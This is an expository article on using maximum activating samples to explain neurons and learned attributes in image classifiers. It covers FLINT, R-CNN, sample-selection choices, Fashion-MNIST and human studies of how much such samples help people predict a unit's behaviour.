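# Explaining neurons and learned attributes in image models by their maximum activating samples, and when the samples say little

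## What maximum activating samples are and what they are meant to explain

Maximum activating samples are the real images that produce the strongest output in one chosen part of an image model. Researchers use them to explain that part because a person can't directly read the numbers inside a trained network but can see what a handful of pictures have in common. They hope that what the pictures share is also what that part of the network detects.

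Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) give a typical example in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*. They trained a classifier on small greyscale pictures of clothes, together with 25 scoring functions that they call attributes. Attribute 24 contributes to the prediction "pullover". To find out what it responds to, one can rank all the training pictures of pullovers by their score on this attribute and look at the top three. The attribute could be responding to the long sleeves, the straight hem, the closed front where a coat would have an opening, the plain fabric, or the outline of the whole garment. An ordinary pullover has all of these, so the three pictures give little ground for choosing among them. Parekh and colleagues settle on long sleeves, and they may well be right, but they did not rely on the three pictures alone. They also knew that the same attribute supports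 the predictions "coat" and "shirt", and they had computer-generated images that exaggerate whatever raises the score.

### Units, attributes and their missing labels

Most of the models in this literature are convolutional networks, which pass a picture through a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Every filter produces a map of numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the input matches the filter and low values elsewhere. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a network whose first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a picture of 224 by 224. Later layers apply their filters to the maps from earlier ones, so their outputs depend on larger and larger parts of the picture.

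A unit is either a whole channel or a single neuron, which is one number at one position in the network. Researchers use these terms loosely, and the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

An attribute is a learned function that gives an image a non-negative score and is meant to stand for one visual property. Some papers call it a concept. Unlike units, which every network has, attributes are added by a designer to help explain the network. In FLINT, the system of Parekh and colleagues, a small extra network turns the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers into attribute scores, and a linear classifier combines these scores into a prediction. If φ_j(x) is the score of attribute j for image x, and w_{j,c} is the weight connecting this attribute to class c, the attribute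 contributes φ_j(x) · w_{j,c} to the score of that class. The prediction "pullover" thus breaks down into a short sum, which would explain the prediction well if we knew what each attribute stood for.

Training does not name what a filter or attribute detects. The labels in an image dataset name classes such as "pullover" or "dog", and training adjusts the filters only to reduce errors in predicting those classes, so a filter can come to match dog noses without being labeled as such. FLINT's attributes are trained to meet further requirements: their weighted sum should agree with the classifier, a decoder should be able to rebuild the picture from their scores, and each picture should activate only a few attributes while the dataset as a whole activates many. An attribute can satisfy all of these without matching anything people have a word for. When Parekh and colleagues trained a version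 without the rebuilding requirement, they found no consistent pattern in most of the attributes. A few such attributes remained even with the requirement.

Concept bottleneck models avoid the problem by starting with named concepts. People mark which concepts are present in each training image, and the network learns to predict those marks. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with systems like FLINT, which learn their concepts without annotation and therefore need a separate step to find out what the concepts are. The simplest way to do that is to look at each concept's maximum activating samples.

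The activation of a unit or attribute is the score it gives to an image. When a channel outputs a map, researchers reduce it to one number, such as its largest value. The probe set is the collection of images that researchers search. The maximum activating samples are the few images with the highest activation, either in the whole probe set or in one class of it. A class-attribute pair is an attribute together with one class whose prediction it supports. FLINT selects three maximum activating samples for each pair.

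The choice of probe set limits what the samples can show. For the pair of attribute 24 and "pullover", the search covers only the training pictures of pullovers, so all three samples would be pullovers whatever the attribute represents. Any information about the attribute must come from how these three differ from the thousands of pullovers that scored lower, which the viewer usually does not see.

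### Where the practice comes from

The idea is older than practical artificial networks. In the 1950s the physiologists Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call the images that excite a cell its preferred stimuli. Nguyen and colleagues present the search for images that excite a unit as the same experiment performed on an artificial network.

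The practice took shape for convolutional networks in 2013, when *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, the paper that introduced the object detector R-CNN, proposed treating a single unit as if it were an object detector. The researchers computed the unit's activation on about 10 million image regions held out from training, sorted the regions by activation, removed overlapping near-duplicates, and displayed the top 16. The layer they examined outputs 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, but it applies the same 256 filters at all 36 positions, so it has only 256 units that do different things. The paper shows six of them in its main text. The top regions are human faces for one unit, red blobs for another, text for a third, and a mixture of dog faces and dot arrays for a fourth. The researchers did not average the top regions, because an average would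 have hidden such mixtures. The unit that responds to dog faces and dot arrays is probably the most instructive of the six, since the two have so little in common that only a few properties, such as small round spots, could account for both.

They described the method as letting a unit "speak for itself". This is partly true because the ranking involves no human judgement, but the people who looked at the samples supplied the words "red blob detector".

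Zeiler and Fergus published their version in the same month. For a random selection of channels, they showed the nine image patches from the ImageNet validation set with the highest activation, each beside a reconstruction of the structure in it that had produced the activation. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues described showing the top nine patches as common practice. A year after the first two papers, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) used paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to name units. The workers looked at the 60 segmented images that most activated a unit, wrote down the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six categories, from simple colours to whole scenes.

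A second line of work builds the examples into the model. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classifies a picture by its distance to a small set of learned prototypes. Training pushes each prototype close to at least one real training image, so that it resembles a real example. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) presents its design as a generalisation of this one, in which the model learns broader concepts instead of similarities to prototypes. The labelling problem then returns, because a concept is only a score and cannot be looked at like a prototype. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore represent each concept by the training images that activate it most, which take the place of the prototypes.

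FLINT named these images "maximum activating samples", often shortened to MAS. The first version of the paper, in 2020, tested them on handwritten digits and sketches from the QuickDraw collection, and a later version added clothes and colour photographs. The name has since spread beyond FLINT, and Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues also apply it to other groups' work.

FLINT also uses synthetic visualisations, which are images made by optimisation. A program starts from noise or a faint picture and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. The result can isolate a pattern that real pictures only show mixed with others, but it often looks unnatural. A maximum activating sample, by contrast, is a real picture that contains the activating pattern along with everything else in the frame.

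### Fashion-MNIST

The clothes in the opening example come from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset that Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf built from the catalogue of the online shop Zalando (*Fashion-MNIST*, 2017). They wanted a harder replacement for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and copied its format so exactly that a programmer only has to change the download address. The dataset contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, split evenly among ten classes: T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot.

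Several of these look alike. Pullovers, coats and shirts all appear as a torso with two long sleeves, and T-shirts differ from them mainly in sleeve length. A long-sleeved dress looks similar to a coat. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots also resemble one another, though the height of the boot and the gaps in the sandal help tell them apart. Trousers and bags don't resemble anything else in the set.

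The way Xiao and colleagues prepared the pictures strengthens the resemblance. They began with one front-view thumbnail per product, 51 by 73 pixels, and left out white products because these barely stand out from the light background. Their program trimmed the empty margins, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, sharpened the picture, mostly near the outlines, centred it, inverted the brightness and discarded the colour. Skipping rows and columns can remove a zip or a row of buttons. Differences in size also disappear, since a child's jacket and a long overcoat both fill the frame. The class labels derive from shape too, as they are Zalando's "silhouette codes", which the company's fashion experts assign by hand and a separate team reviews.

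The outline remains, and there is some evidence that networks rely on it. Li and colleagues trained their prototype network on Fashion-MNIST and found that the 15 prototypes had lost stripes, collars and texture but kept the contour of the garment. They concluded that contour matters more for this task than fine detail. The network still classified 89.95% of the test images correctly, against 99.22% for the same design on handwritten digits. The conclusion is plausible, but compression may explain part of the missing detail. The network compresses each 784-pixel picture into a code of 40 numbers before it compares anything, and such a code tends to lose fine texture first.

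### Which images, and which feature

Most discussions of maximum activating samples conflate two questions: which images activate the attribute, and which feature of those images is responsible. Scoring every image in the probe set and sorting the scores fully answers the first question for that set, with no interpretation needed, but the ranking gives only a clue about which feature is responsible.

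Zeiler and Fergus found a channel in the fifth layer of their network whose nine top patches seemed to have little in common, with various objects in the foreground. The reconstructions beside the patches showed that the channel responded to the grass behind the objects. The ranking was correct, but a viewer who named the channel after the objects would have been wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with a picture of a bird on a branch, which alone cannot show whether the bird or the branch excites the unit.

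Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their maximum activating samples reveal something about an attribute but may not show which aspect of the samples causes the activation. On Fashion-MNIST, the top samples of one attribute for the class "sandal" are shoes with heels. A viewer who saw only these samples might conclude that the attribute detects high-heeled shoes. The synthetic visualisations suggest that it detects something narrower, a thin diagonal stroke with empty space around it.

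Sometimes the top samples are enough to show what an attribute detects. Among the handwritten digits, two of FLINT's attributes support the class "one", and the top samples are upright strokes for one attribute and slanted strokes for the other. Parekh and colleagues consider the samples sufficient there, and this seems right, because a handwritten "one" is a single stroke with few other features that could matter. A pullover has sleeves, a hem, a neckline, a fabric and an outline, and nearly every pullover in the dataset has them in the same places, so the top samples may not show which of these an attribute detects.

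## Selecting the samples

Researchers make several choices when selecting the samples, and most of these can change which images rank highest. The usual order is to choose a probe set, run the model on it, reduce each activation map to one number, rank the images by that number, remove near-duplicates, crop each remaining image to the region that affects the unit, and display the result.

### Which images to search

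Nguyen and colleagues mention the training set and the test set as places to search. They list several drawbacks of searching any existing collection, two of which bear on the choice of probe set. Every unit needs scores on a large number of images, and the collection may lack the most informative ones because the space of possible pictures is vast. The first drawback is less serious than it sounds, since one pass of the model over the images produces the activations of all its units. The second matters more, because if every picture of a bird in the collection also contains a branch, no ranking will separate the two.

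There are usually more training images than held-out ones, so the training set is more likely to contain an extreme case. Fashion-MNIST, for example, has 6,000 training pictures of pullovers and only 1,000 test pictures. But a network can fit a few odd training images individually, and those images may then rank highest for reasons that don't apply to new ones. Held-out images avoid this problem. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, the R-CNN paper, used held-out regions, while Parekh and colleagues take FLINT's samples from the training set. Zeiler and Fergus used both kinds of images. They searched validation images to describe the finished network, and the 1.3 million training images to follow how each channel's strongest image changed during training.

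For a finished model, held-out images seem the better default if there are enough of them. Ranking the training images as well takes little extra computation. If the top samples from the two sets suggest different descriptions, neither description is very trustworthy.

### Reducing a map to one number

A channel produces a map of numbers for each image, but ranking images requires a single number for each. Suppose the map has only four positions. One image gives (8, 0, 0, 0), a strong match in one corner only, and another gives (3, 3, 3, 3), a moderate match everywhere. The first image ranks higher by the maximum, 8 to 3, but the second ranks higher by the mean, 3 to 2. When the maps have the same size, the sum gives the same ranking as the mean, here 12 to 8.

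*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which introduces the explanation method CRP, reports that ranking by the sum tends to bring up images that show the pattern in several places. Ranking by the maximum brings up images with one compact, strongly activating patch, which can be harder to interpret because only a small part of the picture shows the pattern. The sum therefore suits a channel that responds to a texture such as fur or brickwork, and the maximum suits one that responds to an eye or a wheel. The person choosing usually doesn't know yet which kind of channel it is, but can find out with little effort by running both rankings.

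Negative values can make an image rank too low when its map is summed. Many networks set negative values to zero after each layer (an operation called ReLU), but a researcher can also read the map before that step. An image with the map (8, −4, −4, −4) then has a sum of −4 and ranks below an image that gives no response, even though it contains the strongest match in the example. Applying ReLU before summing makes the sum 8.

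A third option is to rank by the value at a single position in the map. R-CNN did this with image regions that a program had cut out and stretched to a fixed size. It worked because an object of interest would fill most of such a region. In an ordinary photograph, the object could sit in a corner that has little effect on the chosen position.

The choice between a single neuron and a whole channel also comes up with synthetic visualisations. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) optimised some images for the neuron at the centre of a map and others for the average of the whole channel. Optimising for the channel produced better-looking images, but they varied with the experimental settings.

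### Duplicates, crops and display

The top of a ranking often contains the same thing several times, especially when the candidates are regions cut from larger images. A dog's face will score highly in every region that contains it, so one dog could fill all 16 places. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* removes such repeats with non-maximum suppression, a standard step in object detection. The program keeps the highest-scoring region, discards any other region that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next region still in the list. Overlap is usually the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, so their overlap is 0.82.

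Overlap can't identify repeats among whole images, because two photographs of the same jumper are separate files. A program can recognise them as near-duplicates only by comparing their pixels or their activations in the network, and someone has to choose how similar two images must be before one is removed. If they must be almost identical, many repeats stay in, but a lower threshold also removes pictures that resemble each other because they share the feature the viewer is looking for.

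Cropping removes the parts of an image that cannot have affected the activation. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a limited window of the input, called its receptive field. This window grows with depth, so cropping helps most in early layers. In the layer examined in the R-CNN paper, the receptive field is 195 by 195 pixels in an input of 227 by 227, about three quarters of the area, so a crop still contains most of the background. Cropping also requires a position to crop around, which the maximum provides (the place in the map where it occurred) but the mean does not.

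The R-CNN paper outlines the receptive field in white on each picture instead of cropping to it, and prints the activation next to it. Printing the activation is useful and should be more common. If the 16 values fall from 1.0 to 0.9, all the pictures are close to the best available match, whereas a fall from 1.0 to 0.3 would suggest that the later ones are included only to fill the row.

Averaging the top images into one picture saves space but loses most of the detail. In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, the averages for higher layers showed only simple trends, while images optimised for the same layers showed detailed properties.

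An automated agent can view the samples instead of a person. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives the top activating images to an agent called MAIA and instructs it to treat them as its primary evidence for naming a neuron. The agent can also request a heatmap showing where the neuron responds in each image, and can run a few small experiments on generated or edited pictures. It is told to rule out explicitly any property the neuron does not need, such as colour, which is often impossible from the samples alone.

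### How FLINT computes its attributes

With an ordinary network, a researcher has to choose which of thousands of units to examine. FLINT builds its attributes into the model in a way that lets it measure how much each one contributes to each class, which narrows the choice.

FLINT trains a classifier together with an interpreter, a smaller network that computes the attributes and combines them into a prediction. The classifier can have any deep architecture. For Fashion-MNIST, Parekh and colleagues used a convolutional classifier with about 800,000 parameters and an interpreter with about 70,000. The interpreter passes the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer through a few layers of its own to produce 25 attribute scores.

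The layers of FLINT's interpreter include a pooling step, so each attribute is already a single number and there is no need to choose between the maximum and the mean. The last step in computing an attribute combines information from all parts of the picture, so there is no region to crop and viewers always see the whole garment.

For a deeper classifier, Parekh and colleagues chose two late layers but avoided the last block. When they used that block, each picture activated only one attribute, and each attribute activated for only one class. Such an attribute repeats the class label, so its top samples would be little more than confident examples of the class.

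Training minimises a sum of four losses:

L = L_pred + β · L_of + γ · L_if + δ · L_cd

L_pred is the classifier's ordinary prediction error. The other three terms shape the attributes, and the constants β, γ and δ weight them (0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST).

**Fidelity to output**, L_of, is a cross-entropy loss that penalises differences between the interpreter's output and the classifier's. Without it, an attribute could strongly affect the interpreter's output but have no bearing on the classifier's prediction. The two outputs still don't always match, so Parekh and colleagues advise using the attributes to explain a single prediction only when both networks predict the same class.

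**Fidelity to input**, L_if, is the squared difference between the decoder's reconstruction and the original image x, (d(Φ(x)) − x)², where d is the decoder and Φ(x) is the list of all attribute scores for x. This ties the scores to visible content.

The loss L_cd promotes both **conciseness** (few active attributes per picture) and **diversity** (many across the dataset). It uses entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread. The entropy of scores v_i is −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = exp(v_i) / Σ_k exp(v_k). Training lowers the entropy of each picture's scores for conciseness and raises the entropy of the average scores over a batch for diversity.

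With two attributes and two pictures, the scores (5, 0) and (0, 5) satisfy both aims. Each picture's scores have an entropy of 0.04, while their average, (2.5, 2.5), has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two attributes. If both pictures had the scores (5, 0), each picture's scores would still be concise, but the average would also have an entropy of 0.04, and the second attribute would go unused. A penalty on the total size of the scores keeps them from growing without limit.

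Conciseness probably makes the ranking more meaningful. If an attribute stays near zero for most pictures, the few with high scores stand out, and it makes sense to ask what is special about them. If its scores were similar for all pictures, the order of the top three would mean little.

### From relevance to three pictures

FLINT first decides which class-attribute pairs are worth showing. It does this with the relevance score, which compares an attribute's contribution with the largest contribution of any attribute to the same prediction. For image x with predicted class c, the relevance of attribute j is

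r_{j,c}(x) = φ_j(x) · w_{j,c} / max_i |φ_i(x) · w_{i,c}|

where φ_j(x) is the activation and w_{j,c} the weight connecting the attribute to the class. Here is an invented example with three attributes:

| Attribute | Activation | Weight for the class | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

Attribute 1 has the highest activation, but attribute 2 contributes more to the prediction because its weight is three times as large. Attribute 3 counts against the class. Relevance is only relative, so a relevance of 1 does not mean that the evidence for the class was strong. If all three contributions were ten times smaller, the relevances would be the same.

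The selection then takes three steps:

1. For every pair of attribute and class, average the relevance over images that the interpreter assigns to that class. In the first version of FLINT, these came from a random sample of 1,000 training images.
2. Keep the pairs whose average exceeds a threshold. The first version used 0.1, and the figures in the current version use 0.2.
3. For each remaining pair, take the training images labelled with that class, rank them by activation, and keep the top three.

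On Fashion-MNIST, 25 attributes and ten classes make 250 possible pairs, and 26 of them have an average relevance above 0.2. With three pictures per pair, a person has a manageable 78 to look at. On the handwritten digits, only 14 pairs exceed this threshold.

Because the threshold applies to average relevance, it can exclude an attribute that matters a lot in a few pictures while keeping one that matters a little in all of them. Suppose an attribute responds to a hood, which is decisive for 15% of the pictures in a class and absent from the rest. Its relevance is 1 for those pictures and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.15 and the pair drops out of the figures. An attribute with a relevance of 0.25 in every picture stays.

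Steps 1 and 3 also use different groups of images. The relevance is calculated from images that the interpreter predicts to be pullovers, while the samples come from images that people labelled as pullovers. An image of a pullover that the interpreter classifies as a coat could therefore appear among the samples even though it wasn't used to calculate the pair's relevance. This probably makes little difference for most classes, but it could matter where the interpreter often confuses one class with another.

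A more important mismatch is that FLINT chooses the pairs by relevance but the pictures by activation. Within one class, the weight w_{j,c} is the same for every picture, so if it is positive, ranking by activation gives the same order as ranking by contribution. Ranking by relevance can give a different order. Suppose an attribute has a weight of 0.5 for some class. In picture A its activation is 4, so it contributes 2, but another attribute contributes 8. In picture B its activation is 2, so it contributes only 1, but no other attribute contributes more. FLINT ranks A above B, although the attribute's relevance is 0.25 in A and 1 in B. Picture A is better evidence of what activates the attribute, but a reader who wants to know what the model uses it for would learn more from B.

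### Ranking within a class or over all images

R-CNN ranks all the regions in its probe set together, while FLINT ranks samples within each class separately. The two approaches show different things, which is easiest to see with an attribute that supports several classes.

In their first version, Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT on QuickDraw, a collection of simple sketches, and found an attribute that responds to blotted textures. People often draw this kind of texture on a cow's belly, and a dense bunch of grapes produces it too. If the grapes scored higher than the cows, a ranking over the whole probe set might show only grapes, with the cows too far down the list for a viewer to see. The viewer would then reasonably call the attribute a grape detector. Ranking within each class prevents this, because every class that the attribute supports gets its own three pictures.

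Ranking only within the class "cow" would cause a different mistake. All the samples would be cows, so the viewer could not tell whether the attribute responds to the texture, the belly, the legs or the whole animal. Ranking the whole set can at least show whether sketches of other things also score highly. If the top images include both grapes and cows, the viewer can rule out most explanations that mention animals.

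A figure of within-class samples also doesn't show how high they rank overall. If the highest activation is 2 among cow pictures and 9 among pictures of grapes, both top pictures appear in the figure as "maximum activating". Printing each picture's activation, or its rank in the whole probe set, would solve this.

With FLINT, the viewer can recover some of the missing comparison by reading the rows for several classes together. Cows and grapes have so little in common that the shared texture is easy to see. In a dataset of 200 bird species, Parekh and colleagues similarly found one attribute for yellow heads and another for long orange or red legs, each supporting more than one species. The species differ in beak, body and background, so a shared head colour stands out. Comparing rows helps only if the attribute supports several classes and those classes differ in other respects. Most attributes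 for the handwritten digits support just one class, and pullovers, coats and shirts differ very little.

It seems best to select samples from the whole probe set first, to see how widely the attribute responds, and then from within each class it supports. Only the second step needs class labels.

CRP can make the selection specific to a class without using labels. It ranks images by a unit's share in the score of a chosen class instead of by the unit's activation. To compute that share, CRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron received 3 from one input and 1 from another, and its own share is 8, the inputs get 6 and 2. CRP and FLINT both use the term relevance for a unit's share, but CRP has to calculate it through every layer after the unit, while FLINT needs only one multiplication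 and one division.

The argument for selecting samples this way is that the images with the highest activation may be unusual ones, where the unit contributes little to the prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* describes channels with similar functions that a network used to make fine distinctions, such as telling a laptop keyboard from a typewriter or a TV remote control by the type of buttons. Samples chosen for each of these classes can show differences that might not appear in a single ranking by activation. However, a unit's contribution also depends on later layers, so an image can rank highly because those layers gave the unit's output a lot of weight, even if the image didn't match the unit especially well. Activation is still the more direct measure of what a unit detects.

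### How many samples to show

Zeiler and Fergus showed nine samples, not just the strongest, to see how much an image could vary and still excite the same channel. Another reason to show several is that a small change in the scores can replace the strongest sample with one that looks quite different. When Zeiler and Fergus tracked channels during training, they displayed only the strongest image for each, and the picture sometimes changed abruptly from one stage to the next because a different image had taken first place.

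More samples also raise the chance of noticing that a unit responds to more than one kind of thing. Suppose a tenth of a unit's strongest images are of a second kind, mixed randomly among the others. The chance of seeing at least one of them is 27% with three samples, 61% with nine, 81% with 16 and over 99% with the 60 that the crowd workers in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* looked at. These figures are optimistic, because a second kind that consistently scores lower than the first will be missing from the top samples even when a reasonably large number are shown.

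The same number of samples is also a stricter selection in a larger probe set. Three of 6,000 pullover pictures are the top 0.05%. The bird dataset has only about 30 training images per species, so the top three are a tenth of the class, and the third may match the attribute rather poorly. The 16 regions in the R-CNN figures came from about 10 million.

Three samples seem too few for an attribute that nobody has examined, though they may be enough to illustrate one whose meaning other evidence has already established. FLINT's figures are closer to the second case because they place a synthetic visualisation beside every sample. Nine to 16 samples are reasonable for a first look. If those are inconsistent, a longer list is useful, up to the number a person can compare without losing track.

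## What people learn from the samples: the human studies

If the maximum activating samples explain a unit, a person who has studied them should be able to predict how the unit responds to pictures they haven't seen. Researchers have tested this since 2020, mostly by showing someone a unit's samples and then asking which of two new pictures activates the unit more strongly. Guessing gives 50% correct answers, so a score well above that means the person had useful information. FLINT's own survey instead measured whether people agreed with descriptions that the researchers supplied.

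### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to try this on the hidden layers of a network. They used Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, a classifier for photographs from the ImageNet collection. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and the other showed nine that activate it least. Between them were two query photographs, one from each end of the activation ranking, and participants had to pick the one that belonged with the strongly activating references. The references were real photographs in some trials and synthetic visualisations in others, and a third set of trials had no references.

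Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural references and in 82 ± 4% with synthetic ones (the margins are two standard errors). Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and were more often confident when they were right. The advantage of natural images surprised the researchers, who had included them only as a simple baseline for the synthetic ones.

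Random guessing gives 50% correct answers, so these percentages make the two conditions look more similar than they are. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses at random in the rest. The proportion of correct answers is then p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1. On this rough model, participants knew the answer in 84% of trials with natural references and 64% with synthetic ones.

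A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied how many reference images participants saw. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 73 ± 4% for natural images and 64 ± 5% for synthetic images. With nine of each, it rose to 91 ± 3% and 72 ± 4%. The rise for natural images supports showing several samples, but some of it comes from adding weakly activating images, which most published figures leave out. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

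The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the ten experts. The researchers had told the non-experts only that a computer program had "favorite images" and that they should find another one. In the first experiment, nine of the 45 units were chosen because they looked especially easy to interpret. Participants did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, and the difference could be due to chance.

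One could object that the natural references had an unfair advantage because the query images were also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on real photographs. This is a good reason to prefer natural samples for predicting which images activate a unit, but a weaker reason to prefer them for finding the feature that activates it. If a unit responds to fur, most of its top photographs will show animals, and so will the query image that strongly activates it. A viewer can match the animals without thinking about fur. A synthetic visualisation of only a furry texture would show more accurately what the unit responds to, but it would be harder to match to a photograph of a dog in a garden.

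The researchers also made the choice as easy as they could, to find an upper limit on how much the references can help. The strong query image ranked between 91st and 110th among the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, and the weak one was among the bottom 20. Participants never had to judge the roughly 49,900 photographs in between, so the 92% applies only to the two ends of the ranking.

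### Covering part of one photograph

A dog's eye and a dog's face nearly always appear together, so a person can pick the right photograph without knowing which of them the unit responds to. The same group designed a follow-up test in which this knowledge would matter. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), the two query images were copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. The researchers placed the square where it left the unit's activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who had learned that the unit responds to eyes should pick the copy in which the eye is visible.

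The network was again Inception V1. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers in all and collected results from 50 for each of five kinds of references. The two first authors also took the test to estimate how well a highly motivated expert could do.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | The two first authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five natural and four synthetic | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
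| Natural, blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

Natural and synthetic references helped the crowd workers about equally, but only a little. People who saw no references were right 60% of the time, and references added only six or seven percentage points. That improvement is statistically significant, but the differences among the four kinds of references are not. If we assume participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about a third of trials with references and a fifth without.

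People could beat chance without references because a network trained to recognise objects tends to respond to objects. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy in which the square hides the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. Participants with references did only about four points better.

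The blurred references did not raise accuracy, which is harder to explain. The researchers had blurred each natural sample except for one patch, chosen to show the part that mattered most to the unit, so participants could see where to look, which ordinary samples don't show. Perhaps they could not work out which property of the patch mattered, or perhaps the blur removed context they needed to recognise what the patch showed.

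The test itself may also explain some of the low accuracy. A square of fixed size can't cover an eye without covering some of the face, and for some photographs the two positions of the square led to similar activations. Participants tended to do better when the activations differed more. Still, every trial had a correct answer, and even the people who designed the test found it in only 73% of trials with natural references. The drop from 92% to 67% is too large to be due to the square alone, and it suggests that much of the earlier success came from differences between the two photographs that had little to do with the unit.

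### Larger models and less extreme photographs

By 2023 image models had become much larger, and there was some reason to hope that their units would be easier to understand, because a model with more units might be able to give each visual property its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the models had learned from 400 million images instead of the usual one million or so. Crowd workers again had to choose between two different photographs. More than 1,900 of them gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

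Accuracy with natural references was about 80% for all nine models. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic references helped less than natural ones in every model except the vision transformers, which the researchers did not test this way because they knew of no generally accepted method for making synthetic visualisations for them. One model had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, which earlier researchers had expected to improve synthetic visualisations. The training did improve them, but natural references still helped far more.

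A further experiment in the same paper gives more evidence of what participants had learned. For two of the models, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on the larger collection, the researchers kept the references and replaced the query images with less extreme ones. In the original version, the strong query image came from the top 200 of about 1.3 million training images. In the new versions, it came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even at the 99th percentile, about 13,000 images activate the unit more strongly.

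Accuracy with natural references fell steeply once the query images came from the 99th percentile, and it fell further at lower percentiles. With synthetic references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers didn't test them at lower percentiles. People who had seen nine top samples could usually recognise another top sample, but had much more trouble recognising an image that activated the unit more strongly than 99% of images do.

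The researchers considered whether this was a fair test. If a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, references from the top would not prepare participants for the queries. The researchers found that the activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the references and the queries belong to the same regime. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because a unit that responds strongly to feathers and moderately to leaves could produce the same smooth curve. The curve shows only how many images have each activation, not what they contain. A less extreme image may also contain the right feature in a small or faint form, so even a participant who knows the feature could overlook it.

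Whichever explanation is right, people's success with the most extreme queries was a poor guide to their success with the others. Nearly every unit became harder to predict when the queries were less extreme, but the size of the drop in performance had little to do with how easy the unit had been at first. Clear, consistent samples therefore do not guarantee that people can predict a unit's response to more ordinary images.

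### From neurons to learned dictionaries

All the studies up to 2023 tried to explain single units. This approach assumes that a network stores each visual pattern in one unit. Many researchers now think that networks store more patterns than they have units, by spreading each pattern over several units and using each unit for several patterns. They call this superposition.

In an invented layer with only two neurons, one measure of fur in a picture produces the activations (3, 1), and one measure of wheels produces (1, 3). The first neuron responds three times as strongly to fur as to wheels. But a picture of a large truck with four measures of wheels produces (4, 12), so on the first neuron it ranks above a picture with one measure of fur, 4 to 3. The top samples would then show both animals and trucks. Ranking pictures by how much of the direction (3, 1) their activations contain avoids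 this problem, because the fur picture contains one measure of it and the truck picture contains none.

Dictionary learning searches for such directions automatically. The version called CRAFT collects a layer's activations for many images in a table A, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

A ≈ Z · Dᵀ

Each column of D is a direction, called a dictionary element, and the matching column of Z gives the amount of that element in each image. Researchers can rank images by a column of Z, as they can by the activation of a neuron or of one of FLINT's attributes.

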